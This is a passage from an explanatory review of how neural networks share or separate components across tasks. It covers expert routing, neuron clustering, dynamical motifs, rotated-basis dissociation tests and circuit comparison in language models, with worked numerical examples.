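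The most successful change replaced the MLP blocks with expert layers. In each layer, a router sends each token to one of eight small networks, and a ninth network processes every token. ScaleZero's main stack therefore has 254.9 million weights, of which about 56 million are active at once. The jointly trained UniZero's stack has 56.7 million, all active, so the improvement may come partly from the extra weights and not only from keeping the games apart.

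Gradient conflict between games was lower in the expert layers than in ordinary ones. Nearly all the conflict in the expert layers was in the one expert, out of nine, that every game uses. This is partly due to how conflict is calculated, because a game's gradient is zero on any expert it doesn't use. Conflict at the output of the image encoder, which all the games share, was about the same with and without experts.

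Pu and colleagues also derive upper limits on the conflict. Let G be the worst conflict on any one expert, M the number of experts and K the number of games. Early in training, when the router's choices are close to random, the limit is

G · (1 − M! / ((M − K)! · Mᴷ))

With eight experts and eight games, the limit is 0.998G, barely below G. With 26 games it is G, because at least two games must share an expert. The benefit depends on what the router learns later. If it learns to send two games to sets of a and b experts, with U experts in common, the limit becomes about G · U/(ab). If each game uses two experts, with one in common, the limit is about a quarter of G.

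During training, each game's tokens became concentrated on fewer experts. But each layer has only eight experts for 26 games, so if every game has one expert it uses most, at least one expert must be the most used by four or more games. The network has four such layers, so a token can take 8⁴ = 4,096 routes, and games could share experts while each uses its own combination. The experts would then be reused components. Ablating them one at a time would show which games fail without a particular expert, which neither the routing nor the conflict shows.

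A variant for the robot tasks also hints at reuse. After the first stage of training, Pu and colleagues froze the network's weights, and at each later stage they added a small set of new ones for the tasks that the network had not yet solved. Training could also scale the contribution of earlier sets by a multiplier between 0.8 and 1.2. The oldest set ended up counting about 10% more than at the start, so the later tasks seem to have built on it. However, because the multiplier could not fall below 0.8, training could not have discarded the old weights even if they were useless for the new tasks.

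## Looking inside small networks: choosing the unit to compare

In small networks, researchers can feasibly ablate every part in turn, and they can train the networks on tasks whose common requirements they know in advance. Even then, whether they find modules depends on the unit they compare. The same network can appear to have no modules when they compare neurons but clear modules when they compare directions in its activity.

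The usual standard of proof for separate machinery is a double dissociation, a concept from studies of brain damage. Removing one part harms task A but not task B, and removing another part harms B but not A. Either result alone is not enough, because the harmed task may just be the harder one, where any damage would show up first.

### Which neurons a task uses

Yang and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks on 20 tasks, most of which neuroscientists commonly give to animals. A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself at every step, so it can remember earlier inputs. In the Go task, the network responds in the direction of a stimulus, and in the Anti task it responds in the opposite direction. In DM1, a decision-making task, it indicates which of two stimuli is stronger. A separate rule input specifies the task.

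A neuron's task variance is how much its activity varies across the different stimuli in a task. To compare two tasks, Yang and colleagues used the fractional task variance:

FTV(A, B) = (Var_A − Var_B) / (Var_A + Var_B)

The score is +1 for a neuron that varies only in task A, −1 for one that varies only in task B, and 0 for one that varies equally in both. A neuron with a variance of 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B scores 0.8. A score above 0.5 means the neuron's variance in A is more than three times its variance in B.

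In an example network, the neurons fell into about 15 clusters, each selective for its own subset of tasks. Yang and colleagues then lesioned the clusters, ablating all the neurons in a cluster at once, and found that one was specialised for the Anti family of tasks.

The most informative lesions involved two tasks in which stimuli arrive through two channels and the network has to judge one and ignore the other. Lesioning one group of neurons ruined the channel 1 task and lesioning another ruined the channel 2 task, which is a double dissociation. A third group took part equally in both tasks, and lesioning it impaired all the decision-making tasks. So a double dissociation shows that each task has something of its own, but the two tasks may still share a great deal.

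The network could also do a delayed version of Anti when it received the rule input Anti + (Delayed Go − Go) instead of the task's own rule input. This suggests that it had a reusable component for the delay. The same arithmetic failed for tasks that require matching stimuli.

Whether clusters appeared depended mostly on the activation function, which converts a neuron's total input into its output. The softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), is always positive and has no upper limit, while tanh runs from −1 to 1. Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks with different settings. Over 80% of the networks with softplus or the similar ReLU function had more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh, or a version of tanh cut off at zero, had only two, the fewest the clustering method allowed.

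Training order mattered too. When networks learned the tasks one after another, with a method that protects weights important for earlier tasks, most neurons took part in both channel tasks.

The same analysis works for other kinds of task. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* applies it to 20 networks trained on five choice tasks and describes one network with both shared and specialised clusters.

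### Dynamical motifs

Clusters show which neurons two tasks share, but not what those neurons compute. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained similar networks on 15 tasks and looked for fixed points, which are states of activity that stay the same for as long as the input does. A ring of fixed points can store the direction of a stimulus, because the activity settles at the matching point on the ring and remains there after the stimulus disappears. Driscoll and colleagues use the term "dynamical motif" for a recurring pattern like this that carries out a particular computation.

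To test whether two tasks use the same motif, they blended the tasks' rule inputs in steps of 5%, from all of one to all of the other, and followed the fixed points. They counted the motif as shared if the points moved smoothly. They tried this on a network trained to remember a direction and then respond either in that direction (MemoryPro) or in the opposite one (MemoryAnti). While the stimulus was on, the activity moved towards a different fixed point in each task. After that, both tasks used the same ring to remember the direction of the response.

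The method gives stronger evidence that two tasks share a motif than that they don't, because even if the fixed points jump suddenly under one way of blending the inputs, another way might connect them smoothly.

Lesions supported the idea that motifs are parts that several tasks share. Lesioning one cluster of neurons impaired only the tasks with a delayed response. Activity during the stimulus hardly changed, but the ring could no longer rotate into the directions that affect the output.

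Motifs are reused components in the strict sense, because tasks combine them in different ways. The MemoryAnti task needs an "anti" motif and a memory motif. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on just two other tasks, each of which supplied one of these motifs. They then froze the weights and trained only a new rule input for MemoryAnti. In a network of 256 neurons, this means learning 256 numbers, one per neuron, while the 65,536 recurrent weights stay fixed.

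The networks learned MemoryAnti about as quickly and as well as networks that had trained on all 14 other tasks. When the earlier tasks lacked the anti motif, learning was much slower or failed. This fits the prediction for reused components based on the ten-task count. Three of the 15 tasks had a stage whose motif no other stage used, so the networks also contained some specialised components.

Networks nearly ten times as large, trained without noise, still shared motifs, so a shortage of neurons doesn't explain the sharing. Motifs might be shared because shared pathways learn faster, as in the neural race.

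Driscoll and colleagues also found similar clusters in tanh networks, but they did not line up with individual neurons. They argue that motifs that might interfere with each other need separate directions in the network's activity. If activity can't be negative and training penalises high activity, the easiest way to separate motifs is to give each its own neurons. This may not be the whole explanation, since Yang and colleagues' networks with tanh cut off at zero also had no negative activity but often failed to form clusters.

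### Masks over weights

Comparing weights can give yet another answer. In *Are neural nets modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) froze a trained network and, for each function it performs, learned a mask that keeps or removes each weight. They trained each mask to remove as many weights as possible while preserving performance on its function, so the remaining weights are enough for that function.

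Csordás and colleagues found that when common networks performed the same operation in two places, the two masks tended not to keep many of the same weights. In one test, a network had to add two separate pairs of numbers, and it largely learned addition twice.

Separate weights make sense for a network that does both sums in one pass, as separate codes did for the simulated drone. It would be more surprising if a network failed to reuse an operation that it needs at different times. Low overlap between masks can also make two tasks look more separate than they are, because each mask keeps only one set of weights that is sufficient for its task. If the network has spare copies of a component, two masks may keep different copies even though both tasks normally use all of them.

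### Rotating the axes

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) turned Driscoll and colleagues' observation about tanh networks into a series of tests. Suppose that task A depends on a quantity *a* and task B on a quantity *b*, and that neuron 1 outputs *a* + *b* and neuron 2 outputs *a* − *b*. Removing either neuron damages both tasks. But half the sum of the two outputs is *a*, and half the difference is *b*. These combinations are perpendicular directions in the network's activity, so rotating the axes separates the tasks completely.

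If the neurons instead output 2*a* + *b* and *a* + 2*b*, the directions for *a* and *b* are only 37° apart, so no rotation fully separates them. A more general linear map can separate them, since (2 × neuron 1 − neuron 2)/3 equals *a* and (2 × neuron 2 − neuron 1)/3 equals *b*.

Saha and colleagues therefore test three kinds of map. A permutation only sorts neurons into groups, a rotation keeps all angles and lengths, and an invertible linear map can also stretch and skew the activity up to a limit. The tests are nested because every permutation counts as a rotation here and every rotation is an invertible linear map. The strictest test a network passes shows how its tasks are arranged.

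Each map divides the activity into a block for task A, a block for task B and a residual block. For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues fit the map so that a simple linear readout can produce each task's answers from that task's block. They then run the network on new trials, setting one block to zero at every step, and score the result:

D = max(0, min(S_A, S_B) − max(C_A, C_B))

S_A is the drop in accuracy on task A from removing A's block, and C_A is the drop on A from removing B's block. S_B and C_B are the corresponding drops for task B. The score is the smaller of the two intended drops (S_A and S_B) minus the larger of the two unintended ones (C_A and C_B).

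In one experiment, ten tanh networks judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, with 87.2% accuracy on both. With a linear map, removing the motion block reduced accuracy to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on colour. Removing the colour block reduced it to 55.8% on colour and 84.6% on motion. These averages give a score of 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.28. This is a strong dissociation, because the score would be 0.37 if each removal reduced one judgement to guessing (50% accuracy) and left the other unaffected. Permutations and rotations scored close to zero.

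Saha and colleagues also trained softplus and tanh networks on 11 of the tasks from 2019. The table compares Anti with DM1, two tasks that they think share no computation.

| | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that favour one task (FTV above 0.5 or below −0.5) | 74% | 30% |
| Score when sorting neurons by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Score after rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Score after a linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

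In the tanh network, comparing neurons reveals no separate machinery for Anti and DM1, but comparing directions in the network's activity reveals a clear double dissociation. Even a learned sorting of the neurons scored only 0.08. The practical maximum is around 0.8, because an answer within 36° of the target counts as correct and a network responding at random would therefore be right 20% of the time. The softplus network passes every test.

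The softplus network scored slightly lower with a linear map than with a rotation, even though every rotation is a linear map. The fitting evidently doesn't always find the best map, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

### Can the fitting create the separation?

The maps are fitted to separate two tasks, so a flexible enough map might separate anything. Saha and colleagues ran two controls on the motion and colour networks. For each fitted map, they tried 100 maps that stretch the activity by the same amounts but in random directions. These scored 0.0009 on average, compared with 0.261 for the fitted maps. They also refitted maps after shuffling the correct answers, which gave a score of 0.010. No control map scored as high as the original fitted map for the same network.

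These controls show that flexibility alone doesn't produce a dissociation. They are less informative about tasks that share a computation, because a random map isn't fitted to anything and shuffled answers leave nothing useful to fit. Pairs of tasks that are known to overlap are better for studying shared computation. For example, DM1 can be paired with a version that adds a delay between the stimuli, or with one that adds a distracting channel. Both versions require everything that DM1 requires and something more.

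Even with the most favourable settings, the linear map scored at most 0.052 on these pairs in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks. This is good evidence that the method does not separate every pair of tasks it is applied to. It also counts against the explanation that the map separated Anti and DM1 merely by finding the signals that identify each task. The overlapping tasks also have different rule inputs, so a map that used those inputs should have separated them too.

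However, DM1 has no computation of its own in either pair, so a double dissociation should fail there. A harder case is two tasks that share most of their computation but each have some of their own, like the two channel tasks, which the method might well give a high score. The motion and colour networks also have separable parts for each task but depend on activity that supports both. Removing the residual block, which belongs to neither task, cut accuracy on both by about 15 percentage points.

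Three details weaken the tanh result somewhat. Saha and colleagues ran the random-map and shuffled-answer controls only on the motion and colour networks, not on the networks that learned 11 tasks. The score of 0.47 is the best over all the block sizes and stretching limits they tried. During fitting, they also kept the version of the map with the largest selective effects, so they chose the map partly for the property the score measures. Testing on new trials reduces the risk that the score reflects luck with particular trials, but it doesn't correct for the advantage of trying many settings. Still, 0.47 is far above 0.002, so I think the separation is real, though its exact size is uncertain.

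### Content, style, grammar and meaning

Saha and colleagues also applied the maps to larger trained models. To separate a picture's content from its style, they rendered 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings. They then fitted a map that puts pictures of the same scene close together in one block and pictures in the same style close together in another. For each new picture, they found the 99 nearest neighbours in each block.

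In Swin-Base, an image-recognition transformer, searching with the style block returned 16.1 times as many neighbours in the same style as searching with the content block. Searching with the content block returned 5.3 times as many neighbours with the same content. After a rotation the ratios were 7.2 and 2.6, and after sorting neurons they were 1.1 and 1.0, where 1 means no separation. Most other architectures gave similar results, but in ResNets, an older type of image network, even a linear map hardly separated style from content.

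The controls worked here as well. With randomly assigned content and style labels, the ratios stayed near 1. The method also didn't separate the content of handwritten digits from their category, which was the expected result because anything that identifies the exact image also identifies the digit.

For language models, one block had to match sentences with the same grammatical structure, and the other had to match sentences with the same meaning. A selectivity of 0 means the correct block has no advantage over the other, and 1 means only the correct block finds matches. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, the linear map had a selectivity of 0.95 for grammar and 0.79 for meaning when only the closest match counted. Sorting neurons scored 0 on both. But paraphrases often share words, so the meaning block may partly be detecting repeated words.

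According to the abstract, removing a block dissociates content from style, and grammar from meaning, but the experiments on these models measure only which matches each block retrieves. The difference matters because a network can carry information in a direction without depending on it. In the motion and colour networks, single directions accounted for 77% and 76% of the variation in the strength of the motion and colour signals, yet removing them changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The vision and language results are therefore evidence that the information can be separated, but not yet that separate parts of the network process it.

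### One world, seven tasks

Another approach is to give a network tasks that could all use the same internal map. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities. Each city appears only as a code such as c_0865, without its coordinates. Seven tasks involve geometric facts, such as the distance between two cities or whether two lines between cities cross.

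Models trained on one task arranged the cities differently from one another. The distance task produced thread-like shapes and the angle task produced a curved surface. Park compared the arrangements using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two models arrange the cities in the same pattern, ignoring rotation and overall size, and near 0 when the patterns are unrelated. Models trained on two or three tasks were much more alike, with a CKA of about 0.85 in the later layers, even when they had no task in common. No model could learn the line-crossing task on its own, but models could learn it alongside any other task.

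So learning several tasks seems to favour one common map. But this evidence comes from comparing separately trained models, and doesn't show whether the tasks inside one model all use the same map. Park tested that more directly by inventing 100 cities in the Atlantic and teaching them to a model that had already learned all seven tasks. If every task uses the same map, a model that learns where the new cities are through one task should be able to use them in the others.

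Training on angles between cities improved performance with the new cities on every task, while training on distances helped only with distances. The training data also included a small set of examples from all the tasks. When Park trained a model on two tasks at once and one was distance, it often did worse than a model trained on only the better of the two. A linear readout of the new cities' coordinates also had nearly ten times the error when training included distance. A model that learned the new cities from the start placed them as accurately as any others, so their location in the ocean wasn't the problem.

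Park proposes that training on distance stores new cities in directions that the other tasks don't use, even though the tasks share a map of the old cities. The evidence for this is correlational, and only one of the seven tasks behaved this way. If Park is right, similar representations, or even a shared map, do not guarantee that what a network learns through one task will be available to the others.

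## Comparing circuits across tasks in language models

A language model with a few billion weights has hundreds of thousands of neurons, too many to ablate one at a time on every task. So researchers estimate each part's importance with a calculation that takes less compute, keep the highest-scoring parts as the task's circuit, and ablate the circuit as a whole. The choices they make in this process can determine whether two tasks seem to share parts.

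### From pairs of prompts to a circuit

The procedure starts with a minimal pair, two prompts that differ only in what determines the answer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", which the model should continue with "are" and "is". Parts of the model that process any English text behave much the same on both prompts, so a difference in activity points to parts that handle singular and plural.

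In activation patching, one runs the model on the first prompt but gives one part the activation it has on the second. If the model then becomes less confident in "are", the part matters. This requires a separate run for every part. Attribution patching estimates the effects for all the parts together:

score = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

Here a is the part's activation on the original prompt, a′ is its activation on the altered one, and L is the log-probability of the correct answer. If the activation falls from 3 to 1 and the gradient is 0.2, the estimated change in L is −0.4.

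The estimate is inaccurate if the gradient changes between the two activations. Suppose L rises by the same amount as a until a = 1 and then stays flat. If a is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, patching lowers L by 1. But the gradient at a = 3 is zero, so the score is zero. Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts. With five points, at a = 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, the average gradient is 0.4 and the score is −1.2, much closer to the true effect of −1. Another method, relevance patching, takes the gradient through a copy of the model in which linear approximations replace the nonlinear steps.

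Arora and colleagues used relevance patching to find about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that almost fully account for its choice between singular and plural verbs. The model still chose correctly when they held the other MLP neurons at their average activation, but it lost nearly all its preference for the correct verb when they held those 200 at their average instead. So a small set of neurons can control a behaviour in a fairly large model. Finding out whether those neurons also serve other tasks requires comparing circuits across tasks.

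### Removing one task's circuit and testing another

Li and Subramani compared six tasks in five models with two to four billion weights. The tasks were addition, true-or-false logic, supplying the right name, choosing an object's colour from lettered options, and two sets of science questions, one easy and one hard. They analysed each model at two levels, once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts (234 to 1,188 per model) and once with single MLP neurons (229,376 to 350,208). At each level, they kept the highest-scoring 10% of parts for each of 1,000 prompts per task. A task's circuit consisted of the parts kept for at least half of its prompts.

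They measured three things. Recurrence is the average share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. Necessity compares ablating the circuit with their matched random ablation, which takes its parts from outside the circuit:

necessity = (accuracy after random ablation − accuracy after circuit ablation) / normal accuracy

The specificity gap is calculated from cross-ablation, which means removing one task's circuit and testing the model on another task. The gap for task A is the drop in accuracy on A from removing A's circuit, minus the average drop on A from removing each of the other tasks' circuits.

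In an invented example, accuracy on a task is normally 90%, and it falls to 70% after a random ablation and 25% after removing the task's own circuit. The necessity is (70 − 25)/90 = 0.5. If removing other tasks' circuits leaves an average accuracy of 27%, the specificity gap is only 2 points. The task therefore depends heavily on its own circuit and almost as heavily on the others.

The gap does not include the random control, so one has to read it together with necessity. It is near zero if every circuit is vital to the task, but also if none is.

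| Parts and scoring method | Recurrence (median) | Necessity (mean) | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, relevance patching | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Integrated gradients finds circuits of heads and MLP blocks that recur from prompt to prompt and are important, but a task depends barely more on its own circuit than on another task's. Relevance patching gives weaker evidence that tasks share components at this level. Disabling the circuits it found did little more damage than disabling random ones, so it may have missed many of the important heads and blocks. The difference in damage between a task's own circuit and another task's also varied by model, from about 13 points in the two Gemma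 models to almost none in the other three.

The neuron circuits are much more specific, which fits Han and colleagues' finding, across 46 tasks, that tasks in different domains share few important neurons. But a task's circuit contains hardly any of the neurons that matter for a single prompt. The contrast remained when Li and Subramani replaced activations with their average instead of zero.

They also tried features from sparse autoencoders in one Gemma model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to describe a model's activity as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. The features were about as specific as neurons, and their recurrence was only somewhat higher (17.3% against 9.4% on average). Rotated directions had separated tasks in small networks where neurons did not, so there was some reason to hope that the features would give circuits that are both specific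 and stable.

Results on the name task suggest why so few features recur across prompts. Ablating the 256 features that did recur left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's most important features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making the name more than 100,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts. Low recurrence is therefore poor evidence that a model solves each prompt by a different method, because a general procedure for finding a name would still activate different features for "Matthew" and "Robert".

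Li and Subramani looked for task-specific components by dividing each pair of circuits into the heads and blocks they share and those found in only one. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components found only in addition's circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. Addition seems to have some components of its own, which could be a specialized module or could just connect shared components for addition.

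### When the method matters more than the task

The two scoring methods often select different parts for a circuit. Their circuits of heads and blocks for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, while the circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did. If two papers study different tasks with different methods, readers can infer almost nothing about the tasks from a low overlap between the papers' circuits.

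Using the same method to find every circuit can make tasks look more similar than they are. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and integrated gradients rank nearly all of them above the attention heads. Keeping the top 10% of the model's 234 heads and blocks gives a circuit of 24 parts. Two circuits that each contain 24 of the 26 blocks must share at least 22, an overlap of at least 0.85 whatever the tasks are. In the Gemma models, true-or-false logic and the name task had identical circuits, but that doesn't mean the two tasks use the same algorithm.

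The threshold and the choice of unit can also reverse the conclusion of a comparison. The next table uses Li and Subramani's circuit sizes for addition in Llama-3.2-3B, found with integrated gradients and averaged over the five other tasks. The chance column gives the number of parts that two random circuits of these sizes would share.

| Parts kept per prompt | Shared | Only addition | Only the other task | Overlap | Shared by chance |
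|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of heads and blocks | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Top 10% of heads and blocks | 26 | 31 | 32 | 0.29 | 5 |
| Top 30% of heads and blocks | 139 | 68 | 70 | 0.50 | 62 |
| Top 1% of neurons | 3 | 301 | 208 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Top 10% of neurons | 51 | 865 | 2,277 | 0.02 | 9 |

At the 1% threshold, addition seems to use mostly its own heads and blocks. At 30%, it seems to share about two thirds of them with another task, although much of that overlap would arise by chance. In cross-ablation, addition's circuit was specific in most of the models at 1% but not at the larger thresholds.

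At the 10% threshold, the overlap falls from 0.29 to 0.02 when the unit changes from heads and MLP blocks to neurons, because two tasks can use the same MLP block but different neurons within it. With either unit, the circuits share about 5.5 times as many parts as random circuits would. The ratio for heads and blocks is inflated, however, because addition's circuit contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, while the random circuits are drawn without regard to whether a part is a head or a block.

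The procedure has another threshold, the share of prompts for which a part must appear. With relevance patching, requiring parts to appear for every prompt instead of half of them reduced the average overlap between tasks from about 0.38 to nearly zero. A single overlap figure is therefore hard to interpret without the chance level and results at several thresholds, and even with these it is weaker evidence than cross-ablation.

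### Evidence that tasks reuse parts

Li and Subramani's results raise the possibility that most tasks need the heads Merullo and colleagues found in both the name task and the colour task. Merullo and colleagues' experiment using the name circuit to repair performance on the colour task is therefore better evidence of reuse than the shared heads.

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) studied tasks with a known relationship. They trained a model with 58 million weights on ten ways of editing a string of symbols. Copying turns ABC into ABC, echoing gives ABCC, repeating gives ABCABC and reversing gives CBA. For each task, they learned a mask that keeps as few neuron activations as possible while preserving the model's output, rather than using attribution patching. As a check, they applied the method to networks built by hand for four of the tasks, and it recovered every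 neuron in the known circuits.

Most pairs of circuits had an overlap between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reversing, swapping the first and last symbols, and moving the first symbol to the end overlapped more with one another, at 0.36 to 0.42. Each of these three circuits contains about 16% of the activations, so two random circuits of that size would have an overlap of about 0.09.

Running a circuit on another task is more informative. The repeat circuit copied strings with 90% accuracy, and the echo circuit did so with 83%, but the copy circuit never successfully repeated or echoed a string. This suggests that the repeat and echo circuits, which are larger, contain what is needed for copying plus something else.

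Mondorf and colleagues also combined circuits. The repeating circuit alone echoed a string in 6% of cases and the reversing circuit in none, but the two combined did so in 78%. However, the combined circuit's accuracy on reversing was only 10%, compared with 96% for the reversing circuit alone, so adding one circuit can disrupt another. Combining the two may have restored enough of the echoing circuit to echo strings, since that circuit shares about half of its activations with each of them. Adding the same number of random activations to the repeating circuit would be a useful control.

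Grammatical tasks also appear to share units in large language models. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) located the units most responsive to each of 67 English grammatical phenomena in seven models. Different kinds of agreement, such as between subject and verb or between "these" and its noun, involved overlapping sets of units. Ablating the units harmed the models' grammar, so the units played a causal role in it.

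In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 Small for units that serve all tasks, one family of tasks, or a single task. Their method locates circuits without altered prompts. For each of 12 tasks, they computed gradients for 100 prompts and five paraphrases of each, then looked for gradient directions common to the paraphrases. They counted a head as shared if it was important for several tasks and its directions were similar in all of them.

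They then restricted the model's residual stream to the directions of a chosen set of units and measured how much this raised the correct answer's score relative to a wrong answer's. Some results appear below, with a range for each family that has several tasks.

| Units | Comparing numbers | Subject–verb agreement | Facts about countries | Name task | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine universal units | 0.86 to 0.99 | 1.74 to 1.79 | 1.25 to 1.47 | 0.86 | 4.51 |
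| Two agreement units | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.53 to 0.80 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 2.20 |
| One country unit | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.59 to 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Six name units | −0.21 to −0.12 | −0.08 to −0.04 | −0.16 to −0.12 | 0.67 | −0.46 |

The nine universal units help on all 12 tasks, and all are attention heads in the first three layers. The more selective heads are in the last five layers. A set of 22 random units lowered the score on 11 tasks, so restricting the stream arbitrarily does not explain the gains. Most of the name units belong to the circuit that earlier researchers traced by hand for that task, which supports the method.

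GPT-2 Small therefore seems to combine general components in its early layers with more selective ones in later layers. However, the two "agreement" units also had a large effect on gender bias, so they may do something broader than agreement, such as matching a word to an earlier noun. The labels also depend on the choice of task families, and some units would be labeled differently if the families changed.

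### The same task or fact through different parts

A model can also use different parts for what looks like one task. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared how models that accept both images and text do tasks such as counting objects in an image and counting words in a text. The image and text circuits shared few components but did similar jobs. Their functions differed mainly in the parts that process the image or the text itself. Circuits with little overlap may therefore still implement the same algorithm.

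Facts are another test case. If a model stores a fact in one place, such as Paris being the capital of France, it should be able to use that fact whether the question is open-ended or multiple-choice. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints from the training of OLMo-3-7B, asking for each fact in six formats. In 47.9% of the cases where the model knew a fact in one format and was competent in another, it did not know the fact in the second format.

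That figure probably overstates how separate the formats are. The model counted as competent in a format once it reliably retrieved 25% of the facts, so it could still fail on up to three quarters of them. Better evidence against a single store comes from a statistical test of whether some facts are easier in particular formats, after accounting for the overall difficulty of each fact and each format. These combinations of fact and format explained 23% of the variation in the final model's results.

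Elhelo and colleagues then searched three other models for heads and neurons specific to one fact in one format. They trained a mask to select parts whose removal reduces performance on that combination but not on the same fact in other formats or on other facts in the same format. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the parts selected for countries' official languages lowered accuracy on the chosen combination by 29% to 89%, depending on the format, and by at most 8% elsewhere.

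They also tested whether the parts carry the fact. They replaced the country's name with a meaningless placeholder, then restored the selected parts' activations from the original question. This recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost to the placeholder.

These results show that separable parts exist, but not that the formats share nothing. The training rewarded masks for being specific, and once a mask had selected a part, the masks for the same fact in other formats could not use it. The recovery test also left the rest of the model running. If the model had one store of facts and separate wiring from it to each answer format, removing the multiple-choice wiring would harm only multiple-choice answers, and restoring its activity would supply the missing fact. The wiring would pass all the tests even though the fact is stored once.

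The parts of the model used for multiple-choice and true-or-false questions were generally harder to separate than those used for questions where the model had to produce the answer itself. Removing them tended to hurt performance on other formats more, or on their own format less. During training, facts the model could produce also transferred to other formats more often than facts it could only recognise.

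Gemma-2-9B depends on different parts when it reasons in writing before it answers. On questions about which country a landmark is in, removing the parts for the question's format lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. The most harmful removals of parts for another format lowered accuracy by at most 8% when it answered directly, but by 11% to 31% when it reasoned first. Apparently, the model retrieves the fact through several sets of parts while it reasons, so it can combine the parts for different formats even though they are separate.

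Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) make a broader comparison, across ten tasks and five models, in *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?* Formal tasks test grammar, while functional tasks require abilities such as reasoning or factual knowledge. Circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with circuits for functional ones, but they also overlapped little with one another, so the overlap results gave no evidence of a single grammar module. Hanna and colleagues did find a division between formal and functional tasks when they tested how well each circuit could perform the other tasks. Circuits for two grammatical tasks may therefore do similar work with mostly different parts.

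## Reading the router in mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models are mixture-of-experts models. Like the game-playing agent ScaleZero, they use a learned router to send each token to a few small expert networks instead of one MLP block. Researchers have to estimate which parts of a model belong to a circuit, but they can log the router's choices directly, with little extra computation. The log shows which experts process each token, but it may not show what each expert specializes in.

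### One token through four experts

Whichever experts a token uses, it still passes through the same attention heads as every other token. Let x be the input to an expert layer for one token. The router gives each expert a score and converts the scores into probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, which sum to 1. Under top-k routing, only the k experts with the highest probabilities run. The layer then adds this to the residual stream:

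y = Σᵢ pᵢEᵢ(x) + Σⱼ Sⱼ(x)

The first sum covers the k selected experts, and Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. The second sum covers shared experts, which process every token without routing. Many models have no shared experts.

Suppose a layer has four routed experts and one shared expert, with k = 2. The router scores the four experts 2.0, 1.5, 0.8 and −0.3 for some token. Raising e to each score and dividing by the total gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, so experts 1 and 2 run. Each expert outputs a long list of numbers. If the first number is 2 for expert 1, −1 for expert 2 and 0.5 for the shared expert, the layer adds 0.50 × 2 + 0.30 × (−1) + 0.5 = 1.2 at that position. Some models first rescale the selected probabilities to sum to 1, which changes the weights to 0.625 and 0.375 and the result to 1.375.

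A high router probability does not guarantee that an expert has a large effect. If expert 1 had output 0.1 instead of 2, it would have contributed only 0.05, which is smaller in magnitude than expert 2's contribution of −0.3.

Training can also settle on a few experts and leave the others nearly idle, which wastes their weights. Developers therefore usually add a load-balancing term to the loss:

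L = n Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

Here n is the number of routed experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts and one expert per token, the term is 4 × 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1 when tokens and average probabilities are spread evenly. If two experts each receive half the tokens with an average probability of 0.4, the term rises to 4 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.6. Training lowers it by spreading tokens more evenly.

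This gives each expert a rough quota of tokens. OLMoE, an open model examined in several studies, has 64 experts per layer and runs eight of them on each token. If the experts are used evenly, each handles one eighth of all tokens, whether or not the text contains 64 equally common kinds of work.

### From competing experts to conflicting claims

The idea is much older than language models. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues trained several small networks, called experts, together with a gating network. Their loss made the experts compete, so the expert that did best on an example learned most from it. Each expert came to handle its own subset of the examples.

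Large language models gave less consistent results. Mixtral has eight experts per layer and runs two of them for each token. The Mixtral paper (2024) compared routing across kinds of text and found no experts that clearly specialized in subjects such as biology. DeepSeekMoE divides its experts into smaller ones and adds shared experts to hold common knowledge, and its paper reported stronger specialization. The OLMoE paper also reported experts associated with particular domains.

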